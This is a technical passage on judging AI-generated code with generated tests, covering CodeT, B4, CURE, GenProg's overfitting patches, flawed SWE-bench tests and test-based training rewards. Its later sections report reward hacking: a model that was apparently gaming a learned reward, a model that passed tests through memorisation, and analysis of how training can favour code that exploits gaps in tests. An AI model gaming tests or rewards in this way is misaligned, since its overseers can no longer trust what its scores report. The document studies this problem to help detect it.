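Here n_x of the N candidates and n_y of the M tests are supposedly correct. The other candidates have m₁ results on the supposedly correct tests, of which n₁ are passes, and m₀ results on the supposedly wrong tests, of which n₀ are passes. The Beta function, B(a, b) = ∫₀¹ tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ dt, comes from averaging over the unknown probabilities. A large α favours large groups, and a large β expresses the belief that wrong candidates seldom pass wrong tests.

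For A and B, n_x = 2 and n_y = 3. Together, C and D pass three of six runs on the supposedly correct tests and three of four on the others. With α = β = 10, the score for A and B is 1.20 × 10⁻¹², about ten times C's score of 1.15 × 10⁻¹³. But if B had the same fault as C, B4 would score the faulty pair, B and C, about 17,000 times as high as A.

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared these scores on problems for which some but not all candidates were correct. The table shows how often each method chose a correct program. Each model wrote both the programs and the tests.

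| Model and problems | Random choice | Tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 65.3% | 58.2% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| Codex, APPS competition problems | 7.9% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 25.2% |

B4's advantage over CodeT was largest on hard problems. With two of the models, counting passes did worse than choosing at random, so adding up unreliable tests can be worse than not using them.

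Their theorems describe when each simple score works. Counting passes becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but with a fixed set of tests it becomes unreliable as the number of wrong candidates grows, because one of them will eventually score well by chance. More candidates improve CodeT if a large enough share of them is correct, and make it worse otherwise.

### Up to 100 tests for 200 candidates

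Ma and colleagues measured how much adding tests improves plain counting. For each HumanEval+ problem, one model wrote 200 candidate solutions and another wrote 100 tests. A test could contain several inputs, and a candidate passed only if it gave the expected output for every input. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller sets of candidates and tests to estimate accuracy at each size.

More tests raised accuracy with every combination of models. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, the gain was about 11 percentage points for candidates from Llama3-8B and 5 for those from the stronger Llama3-70B. Gemma-2-27B was a much worse test writer than Llama3.1-70B when each wrote one test per problem, but with 100 tests the two were about equal. More candidates usually raised accuracy too, but lowered it with one combination of models, which fits the theorem about lucky wrong candidates.

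To study difficulty, the researchers removed problems for which no candidate was correct and divided the rest into five equal groups by the share of correct candidates. Extra tests helped most on the harder problems. On an easy problem most candidates are correct, so choosing by even a poor score still tends to yield a correct one.

The researchers tried to use this by estimating each problem's difficulty and writing more tests for the hard ones. With the same total computation, this added at most about half a percentage point on MBPP+. The gain may be small partly because of their rule for dividing the tests among problems, which uses the chance of getting at least one correct program in b attempts, 1 − (1 − λ)ᵇ, where λ is the share of correct programs. That formula suits deciding how many candidate programs to write, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not suit deciding how many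 tests to write.

They also trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests, using examples that a reference solution passed and that wrong programs from a weaker model failed. The next table compares single tests with 100 tests combined, for candidate programs from Llama3.1-8B. The combined result accepts whichever candidates pass the most tests and rejects the others.

| Test writer | Right verdicts, one test | Right verdicts, 100 tests | Accepted programs that were wrong, one / 100 | Rejected programs that were correct, one / 100 |
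|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.0% | 74.2% | 13.7% / 20.4% | 46.1% / 30.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 73.7% | 78.3% | 11.1% / 17.2% | 34.5% / 26.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 69.6% | 80.5% | 11.2% / 16.5% | 38.6% / 22.7% |

Combining tests greatly reduced the share of correct programs among the rejected ones, but increased the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones. One likely reason is that some candidate always passes the most tests, even when every candidate is wrong. If a judge must be able to reject every candidate, it needs a fixed standard as well as a ranking.

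Llama3.1-70B wrote the best individual tests, but CodeRM-8B's tests worked better in combination. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because CodeRM-8B's tests are more varied. Variety would help because extra tests add little if they repeat the same few checks.

In a separate comparison with 100 candidates from Llama3-8B, counting passes on CodeRM-8B's tests chose a correct program for 72.0% of the HumanEval+ problems, compared with 65.3% for CodeT and 53.6% for a random choice. CodeT used tests from Llama3.1-70B, but counting passes on that model's tests also reached 72.0%. The two methods prompted for tests differently, and only the counting method bundled several inputs into one test, so the results don't show that counting is the better score. On the harder LiveCodeBench, CodeRM-8B's tests raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

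### When more tests help

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the CURE training method, gives a condition for more tests to help. It compares one correct candidate with one wrong candidate and uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that a test is correct.
- p_01 is the chance that the wrong candidate passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that the wrong candidate passes a wrong test.

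The correct candidate passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. It therefore gains a point on the wrong candidate when a test is correct and the wrong candidate fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point when a test is wrong and the wrong candidate passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. On any other test the two candidates tie. The expected margin per test is

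μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

In terms of the four classes of test, μ is the expected share of fault-revealing tests minus the expected share of fault-enforcing ones.

As the number of tests m grows, the chance that the correct candidate passes more tests than the wrong one approaches 1 if and only if μ > 0. The theorem's proof uses the law of large numbers, which implies that the average margin over many independent tests converges to μ. If μ is negative, the chance approaches 0, and if μ is 0, it approaches one half.

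The table shows three cases. The last three columns, calculated from the same model, give the chance that the correct candidate passes more tests.

| p_u, p_01, p_00 | μ | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.32 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0 | 43% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.06 | 32% | 19% | 0.5% |

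The first two cases have equally accurate tests. They differ only in how often the wrong candidate passes the wrong tests, and that is enough to make the tests useless. In the third case, each additional batch of tests makes the judge more confident in the wrong program.

Rearranging μ > 0 gives the accuracy that tests need:

p_u > p_00 / (p_00 + 1 − p_01)

With p_01 = 0.4 and p_00 = 0.1, tests help if more than one in seven is correct. If p_00 rises to 0.9, more than three in five must be correct.

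For μ > 0, the paper also gives a lower bound on the chance that the correct candidate is ahead:

P ≥ 1 − exp(−μ²m/8)

For 100 tests in the first case, the exponent is −0.32² × 100 / 8 = −1.28, and the bound is 1 − 0.278, or about 72%. This is very cautious, since the true chance is almost 100%. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its expected value, but assumes a wider range for each margin than necessary. Each margin lies between −1 and 1, so the usual form of the inequality allows dividing by 2 instead of 8, which raises the bound to 99.4%.

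The theorem covers only one wrong candidate at a time, but a judge must rank the correct candidate above all of them. Adding up the individual risks gives an upper bound on the chance that any wrong candidate ties with or beats the correct one. If there are 199 wrong candidates, each with μ = 0.32, then 162 tests keep that chance below 5%. With μ = 0.11, the same calculation gives about 1,370 tests.

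### What the theorem takes for granted

The model treats tests as independent, but one misunderstanding can affect many of them. A model that thinks the median of an even-length list is the larger middle value will write the wrong answer for most such lists. If the margins on any two tests have a correlation of ρ, then m tests give an average as precise as that of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With ρ = 0.1, 100 tests are worth about nine, and no number of tests is worth more than ten. This is a reason to vary how a judge gets its tests, for example by using different models or separate sessions.

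The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are constant, which can be reasonable only within one task. If μ is 0.32 on four fifths of a judge's tasks and −0.06 on the rest, the average is 0.244, which looks good. By the figures in the table, the correct candidate then beats a wrong one about 82% of the time with ten tests and 84% with 100, but only 80% with 1,000, because with that many tests the judge gets nearly all of the tasks with negative μ wrong.

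Data from Chen, Hong and colleagues suggest that such differences matter. Their simulations used p_u = 0.3, p_01 = 0.4 and p_00 = 0.1, rounded from values measured on CodeGen's HumanEval programs and tests. These give μ = 0.11, even though 70% of the tests are wrong. With 100 tests, a correct candidate should beat any particular wrong one about 98% of the time. Counting passes should therefore do far better than chance even with dozens of wrong candidates, but on CodeGen's real programs and tests it did slightly worse than chance.

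Averages probably hide the cause. Across HumanEval problems, the researchers found that p_01 was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. They also warn that p_00 can rise when a model misreads a problem, because its wrong tests may then exactly match what its wrong programs do. If a model copies a faulty candidate's outputs into its tests, p_00 for that candidate is close to 1.

Finally, a correct candidate must never pass a wrong test or fail a correct one. This assumption fails when a task allows several acceptable answers. Writing p_11 and p_10 for the correct candidate's chances of passing correct and wrong tests, the margin becomes

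μ = p_u(p_11 − p_01) + (1 − p_u)(p_10 − p_00)

In the first case above, if the correct candidate passed only half of the correct tests, μ would fall from 0.32 to 0.02. CodeT and B4 would also have trouble, because they put correct candidates that return different acceptable answers in separate groups.

### A reward for test writers

CURE turns μ into a reward for writing tests. For each training problem, a model writes several programs and several tests, and the trainer runs all the programs on all the tests. A program counts as correct if it passes every reference test that comes with the problem.

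Suppose W of the programs are wrong and w of those pass a new test. The test's reward is

- W − w if every correct program passes the test,
- −w if any correct program fails it.

Suppose ten programs are wrong and three of them pass a test. The test's reward is 7 if the correct programs also pass and −3 otherwise. This calculation follows the paper's explanation, which refers only to the correct programs. The printed formula multiplies over all programs, which would rule out a positive reward whenever one of them was wrong. If no program is correct, the first condition holds automatically and even an absurd test would get a reward of W, so a trainer has to leave such cases out.

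This rule removes the easy rewards for trivial and absurd tests. A trivial test that every program passes earns W − W = 0. An absurd test that every program fails, including at least one correct one, also earns 0. Only tests that separate wrong programs from correct ones earn a positive reward, and tests that favour wrong programs lose points.

The wrong programs serve the same purpose as mutants in a mutation score, but their faults are the model's own mistakes, so it learns to write tests that target those mistakes. The wrong programs also get harder to catch as the model improves at programming, because the same training rewards programs for passing the reference tests.

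The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,500 competition problems, with 16 programs and 16 tests per problem. The table gives results for the 14B model before and after training. In the last column, the judge picks the program that passes the most of the model's own tests.

| Problems | Correct tests | Single program correct | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% / 73.3% | 36.4% / 47.5% | 51.7% / 60.2% |
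| MBPP | 72.8% / 91.6% | 76.3% / 78.5% | 83.2% / 88.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% / 81.4% | 33.5% / 40.5% | 45.1% / 50.5% |
| CodeContests | 43.8% / 86.0% | 25.6% / 32.1% | 33.4% / 44.4% |
| CodeForces | 20.7% / 82.3% | 7.3% / 12.1% | 12.5% / 25.9% |

Test accuracy rose far more than the accuracy of the chosen program, partly because tests cannot identify a correct program when every candidate is wrong, which must be common on CodeForces. The tests were also already useful before training, even though most were wrong. On LiveBench, only 28% of them were correct, yet they raised accuracy from 36.4% to 51.7%. This is consistent with the theorem if the tests' mistakes seldom matched those of the wrong programs.

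Since training improved the programs too, the table doesn't isolate the effect of better tests. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, but tests from a 4B model trained with CURE replaced its own. The accuracy of the chosen program rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points over the five collections. With GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 1.8 points. The researchers ran each selection experiment only once, so small differences on a single collection are uncertain.

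They also compared CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives a test 1 point if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. Under the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. Under CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, μ would be 0.36 with the simpler reward and 0.42 with CURE's. A judge using tests from the model trained with CURE's reward would then need about a quarter fewer of them for the same reliability.

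### Filtering and weighting the tests

Without a trained test writer, a judge can try to discard bad tests or give them less weight. *ConVerTest*, the system in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), tries to discard them. It samples tests repeatedly and looks for answers that recur, while a separate process writes candidate programs and checks them with follow-up questions. It then measures agreement between the programs and tests, as CodeT does, but uses it to decide which tests to keep.

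In the matrix at the start of this section, such a filter would keep the three tests that A and B pass and remove the two wrong ones. If B shared C's fault, the winning group would be B and C, and the filter would remove the only test that reveals the fault. Filtering by agreement reinforces the largest group's behaviour, so it works only under the same conditions as CodeT.

Votes can also carry different weights. *DuET* (2026) predicts the expected output for an input both by running code that a model has written from the task description and by having a model work through pseudocode, an informal outline of the program, without running it. A majority vote then combines the answers, weighting each method by how well its own answers agree. Errors in the details of the code may not affect the pseudocode, but a misreading of the task can affect both.

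Calculating probabilities more exactly from the same matrix seems to help little. B4 simplifies the calculation by treating the members of a group as either all correct or all wrong, although a wrong candidate could have matched a correct one by luck. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) calculates the exact probabilities under B4's model. With B4's usual settings, using the exact probabilities changed none of 2,421 choices on 807 matrices, and none of 4,035 choices on 1,345 matrices from another archive. Cai also tried 80 other settings on the second archive, and the top choice changed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons. Four of these changes improved the expected result and five made it worse. Any real gain would therefore have to come from better prior assumptions or better evidence.

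According to Cai, a recent method called DyB4 uses a small set of labelled examples to adjust B4's assumptions during training. Another recent system, BACE, uses the input and output examples published with a task to keep its programs and tests from converging on a shared mistake. BACE also allows for a correct program sometimes passing a wrong test, which CURE's theorem and B4 rule out.

Suppose the median task came with one reliable example, that `[1, 2, 3, 4]` should give 2.5. C and D fail it, so a judge could reject both, no matter how many generated tests they pass. The judge could also discard the tests that expect 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and 4 for `[4, 2]`, because no remaining candidate passes them. The example would still rule out the faulty candidates if B shared C's fault, a case in which CodeT and B4 both choose wrongly.

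Where a task has no such example, a judge can use more compute for its tests, but the compute required limits how many it can write. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT as a comparison method with up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+, but only up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems and solutions made tests take much more compute. The LiveCodeBench problems are also harder, and Ma and colleagues found that extra tests help most on harder problems.

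## When programs are optimised to pass the tests

A test suite can be adequate for checking programs that people write in good faith but inadequate when a search optimises programs to pass it. Suppose a suite for `median` contains only `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` and `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`. A function that always returns 2 passes both tests. Nobody trying to compute medians would write it, but a search that tries many programs and keeps whatever passes could easily produce it.

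The chance that a passing program is correct depends on how the program was produced as well as on the tests. Suppose 70% of programmers' attempts at a task are correct, and 10% of the wrong ones pass the tests. Then 3% of all attempts are wrong but pass, and about 96% of the passing programs are correct (0.70/0.73). Now suppose a search makes random edits to a faulty program, one edit in 10,000 is correct, and only 0.1% of the wrong ones pass. Out of 10,000 edits, one correct edit and about ten wrong ones pass. Only about 9% of the passing edits are correct, even though the tests reject a larger share of the wrong programs than in the first case.

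### How GenProg repairs a program

The best-documented precedent is automated program repair, which tries to fix faults without a programmer. In the generate-and-validate approach, a tool produces many candidate patches (changes to the code) and runs the tests on each. GenProg, a prominent tool of this kind for programs in C, works as follows:

1. It starts with a faulty program and a test suite. The passing tests represent behaviour to keep, and at least one failing test exposes the fault.
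2. It runs the tests and looks for code that runs in the failing ones, giving different weights to code that also runs in passing tests. These are the places it will change.
3. It creates a population of random patches. Each deletes code or copies code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.
4. It runs every patched program on the tests and scores it by a weighted count of the tests it passes.
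5. It selects patches at random, favouring those with higher scores, then combines and alters them to make the next generation, and goes back to step 4.
6. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out. Finally, it removes any part of the patch that the tests don't require.

GenProg uses the same kind of genetic algorithm as EvoSuite, but it evolves the program and keeps the tests fixed. Its score also gives the search less guidance, because usually only one test fails at the start, so a half-finished repair scores no better than the original program. RSRepair (also known as TrpAutoRepair) is a simpler tool that tries single random edits, and it reportedly finds patches in fewer trials than GenProg. Another tool, AE, searches without randomness.

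### Most of the passing patches were wrong

The published results for these tools looked impressive until Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They call a patch plausible if it gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it repairs the defect. The table shows, for each tool, the number of defects with at least one plausible patch and the number with at least one correct patch. The last row is a tool the researchers built for comparison.

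| Tool | Reportedly repaired | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's total fell from 55 to 18 because of bad oracles. Some test scripts checked only that the program reported a normal exit, whatever its output. In libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts did this. The further drop from 18 to 2 came instead from patches that gave correct outputs on all the suite's inputs but failed on others.

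Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, either by deleting code or by making a function return early. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the suite pass. In libtiff, for example, a safety check against oversized numbers rejected something it should have accepted. One test exposed this fault, but no test required the check to reject anything. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole.

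Kali, the comparison tool, can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement, and it accepts the first change that passes the tests. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the three tools with more elaborate searches.

Qi and colleagues then fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it found none. The stronger suites eliminated the wrong patches, but they couldn't produce correct ones that GenProg was unable to build or unlikely to reach. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) discusses the same results and describes GenProg's possible patches as containing few correct ones and many more that are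 plausible but wrong, as in the second calculation above.

The developers who wrote these suites knew what the programs were for and wanted to repair them, so they could rely on tests that left much of the intended behaviour unchecked. Leaving those gaps does not necessarily mean they were careless.

### Measuring overfitting with a second suite

A patch overfits if it passes the tests used to find it but fails others that check the same requirements. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured this on 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to cover every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave one suite to the repair tool and kept the other to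 check the patches.

When the instructor's test suite was the target, GenProg patched 60% of the programs it was run on. Every patch passed all the instructor's tests, by definition, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program had already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. Patches overfitted less when the target suite was larger. They overfitted much more when the generated tests were the target and the instructor's tests were held out, even though the generated suite had full branch coverage and correct expected results.

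One of the assignments was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program was right except when the first number was the largest and the third was the median, in which case it returned nothing. The generated suite had six tests, with the inputs (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 3). One of GenProg's patches in effect added the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". Among the test inputs, only (2, 0, 1) meets this condition, and its third number is the median, so the patched program passed all six tests. But it returned 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), where the original had correctly returned 6. Of the six possible orders of three different numbers, the student's program failed on one and the patched program failed on two.

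Another run on the same tests, with a different random seed, produced a patch that returns the third number when no earlier rule applies. This patch is correct for every input. The researchers object to its checks for equal numbers, but if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The six tests gave the same results for this patch and the bad one.

The students overfitted too. They could submit as often as they liked, and after each attempt they learned how many of the instructor's tests had passed, but not which ones. Their final programs did slightly better than the tools' patches on held-out tests, but the difference was not significant. When people don't understand a problem well and want a higher score, they may also try changes until the score rises, so they can overfit even when acting in good faith.

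### What the field tried next

Many researchers tried generating more tests. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) lists four systems, Opad, DiffTGen, UnsatGuided and PATCH-SIM, that generate inputs for behaviour the original suite leaves out. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) reports that DiffTGen identified wrong patches from several tools, including GenProg and Kali. But *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found, in an experiment on 224 faults from Defects4J, that generated tests often changed which patch the tool produced but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. The oracle problem limits generated tests because, when their expected outputs are recorded from the unpatched program, they also record the fault that needs repair.

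Held-out suites let researchers measure overfitting reliably, and Smith and colleagues used theirs to reject two proposed remedies. Trimming patches to their smallest form did not reduce overfitting. Combining patches from up to 20 runs by majority vote did not help either, except for a negligible gain in one case where the individual patches were poor. A held-out suite stops being a reliable measure if a developer keeps choosing patches by their results on it, because the patches are then optimised to pass that suite too.

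Ranking patches improved the results more. Prophet learns what successful patches tend to look like from developers' past changes, and tries similar candidates first. Qi and colleagues report that it found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with GenProg's two. Ranking probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Prophet could also make edits that GenProg could not. Still, ranking added information that the tests had not provided about which repairs people consider sensible.

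Human review remains the usual way to decide whether a patch is correct. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) generated up to 200 patches per fault. Two of its authors inspected every patch that passed the tests and accepted those that behaved like the developers' repair. This is slow, and it works only if reviewers check for correctness. In an earlier study, developers found GenProg's patches at least as easy to maintain as human ones. Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in the study indicated that anyone had noticed the patches were wrong.

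### When the tests are a benchmark

A benchmark for code models is a set of tasks with tests, and a model's score is the share of tasks on which its program passes. Developers want high scores, so benchmark tests can become a target even if no model trains on them. Scores are too high when tests accept wrong code (false passes) and too low when they reject correct code (false fails).

Early work concentrated on false passes. EvalPlus (Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended HumanEval with inputs that language models proposed, guided by a reference solution (*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, 2026). *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 92.7% on the original tests and 87.2% when the new ones were included.

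*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for SWE-bench, where a model must resolve a real issue in an open-source Python project. The tests come from the change the developers made to resolve the issue. UTBoost uses GPT-4o to choose where in the project to add new tests and to write them, then runs them on both the developers' patch and a model's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide by hand whether the original tests were too weak. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. A model's patch passed the original test, which had gaps in both the x and y values, but raised an error on a new test with gaps only in x.

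The new tests exposed weak suites in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a set that human reviewers had already screened. On those tasks, 28% of the patches that had passed in Lite were wrong, as were 16% in Verified. Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches across the two sets, including some that had passed because the benchmark's software parsed the test logs incorrectly. Correcting the results changed 18 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on the Verified leaderboard. There may be more weak suites, since the method finds only those that GPT-4o's tests expose.

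To find false fails, a researcher has to look at the tasks that models fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task did not mention. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution without a function of that name failed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. One such task described a single problem with a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

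Some models passed tests like these anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task never named, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Passing a test that requires something nobody could infer from the task may be a sign of memorisation rather than skill.

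OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents working with a researcher investigated these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The other categories were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions.

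The best models already passed 80.3% of these tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. The broken tasks therefore include some that are too easy to pass as well as some that are nearly impossible, and a single corrected score would require a separate estimate of each kind.

### When the tests are a training reward

In reinforcement learning for code, a program's test results determine its reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make programs with high rewards more likely. The data sets used for this training often have weak tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong. In CodeContests, 46% of the passing programs have the right logic but are too slow for the human-written tests.

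Random inputs tend not to reveal that a program is slow. Suppose a task asks for the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program that walks each path separately takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program looks fast. On a tree that is a single long chain, the program takes about four times as long when the number of nodes doubles.

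He and colleagues therefore have a language model describe flawed solutions and write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions fail. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions, at least two of which must agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The share of accepted programs that were correct was about 11 percentage points higher than with existing tests. They also report that models trained against better tests wrote better programs. Their method avoids much of the oracle problem, but only for the 68% of their coding problems that came with a human solution.

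Zeng and colleagues used tests written entirely by models. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing programming questions and proposed about 20 tests for each. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then wrote one program per question, and the researchers dropped every test that this program failed. This left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each. In training, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The table gives scores on independent benchmarks before and after training.

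| Starting model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2% / 77.4% | 67.7% / 68.3% | 29.0% / 30.1% | 49.6% / 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 53.0% / 78.0% | 62.9% / 69.3% | 28.7% / 28.5% | 44.4% / 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 86.0% / 84.8% | 71.4% / 71.7% | 34.2% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 55.9% |

The base model gained 25 points on HumanEval+ after only 80 training steps, but nothing on the harder LiveCodeBench. This could be a form of overfitting to easy tests, or the base model could have learned to present its answers properly, which matters most on tasks it could nearly solve already. The "Instruct" version of the same model, which had already had other training, started at 86.0% and gained almost nothing overall.

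A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues is a clearer warning. They trained a scoring model on test results, then used its scores as the reward instead of running tests. The base model still reached 75.6% on HumanEval+, but its score fell from 28.7% to 25.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 45.8% to 41.9% on one part of BigCodeBench. The researchers suspect reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at the task. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the scoring model gave slightly better average results than the tests did.

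Their filter has the same weakness as any rule that keeps only passing tests, because the stronger model's program may be faulty too. The all-or-nothing reward also penalises correct programs when any test is wrong. If each of 16 tests had an independent 95% chance of being right, all of them would be right for only 44% of the questions (0.95^16), and a correct program would score 0 on the rest. A wrong test that every candidate fails does no harm when a judge only counts passes, but here it means every candidate scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

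Other experiments also report gains on independent tests. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained a model once on synthesised tests and once on the tests that came with the questions, and found the synthesised ones highly effective on LiveCodeBench. The two runs used different software to execute the programs, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* reports that Qwen3-32B gained 3 points on LiveCodeBench from new tests aimed at faulty programs, combined with a reward designed to tolerate test errors. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, tests from CURE's small test writer improved a larger model about as much as reference tests did.

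The evidence in *ATGen* (2025) is harder to interpret. Its test generator is trained on programs whose bugs become harder to catch. A code model's reward kept rising when this generator supplied the tests, but levelled off when UTGen supplied them. However, each reward curve was measured with tests from the same generator used to train the code model. A rising curve could mean that the programs improved or that they came to suit that generator's tests, and only a separate test suite can show which happened.

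### Where the comparison with repair breaks down

GenProg starts each repair from scratch, so exploiting a gap in one test suite doesn't affect its next repair. It also tries thousands of edits against the same few tests. A language model in training usually writes its program from the task description without seeing the tests, and it starts out writing code much as people do. It is therefore less likely than GenProg to produce code such as a median function that always returns 2. But its parameters carry over from task to task, so it can learn what the tests for many tasks have in common, including what they usually don't check.

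A small calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a model writes a correct median function with probability q and the faulty one otherwise, and the two earn average rewards of R_c and R_f. The expected reward is qR_c + (1 − q)R_f. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the log-odds of the correct version in proportion to

q(1 − q)(R_c − R_f)

If the test writer never uses lists of even length, both versions earn the same reward. Training then does nothing to correct the fault, and a minor advantage can decide which version becomes more common. For example, if the faulty version is shorter and leaves less room for other mistakes, it will earn slightly more on average and spread. If the test writer mistakenly uses the larger middle value as the expected median of an even-length list, R_f exceeds R_c and training favours the fault directly.

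A test writer's habits matter more than isolated errors in the tests, because isolated errors push the model in different directions on different tasks and partly cancel out. If a test writer rarely tries empty inputs, a model is rarely penalised for ignoring them in the thousands of programs it writes during training, and it may go on ignoring them afterwards.

Holding out some of the same writer's tests would not reveal this, since they would have the same gaps. Smith and colleagues' two suites came from different sources, an instructor and a tool, so each could reveal gaps in the other. A similar check here would be to train two copies of a model, each on a different writer's tests, and run both writers' tests on the programs from each copy. If each copy did clearly better on its own writer's tests, it would probably have learned that writer's habits along with the tasks.
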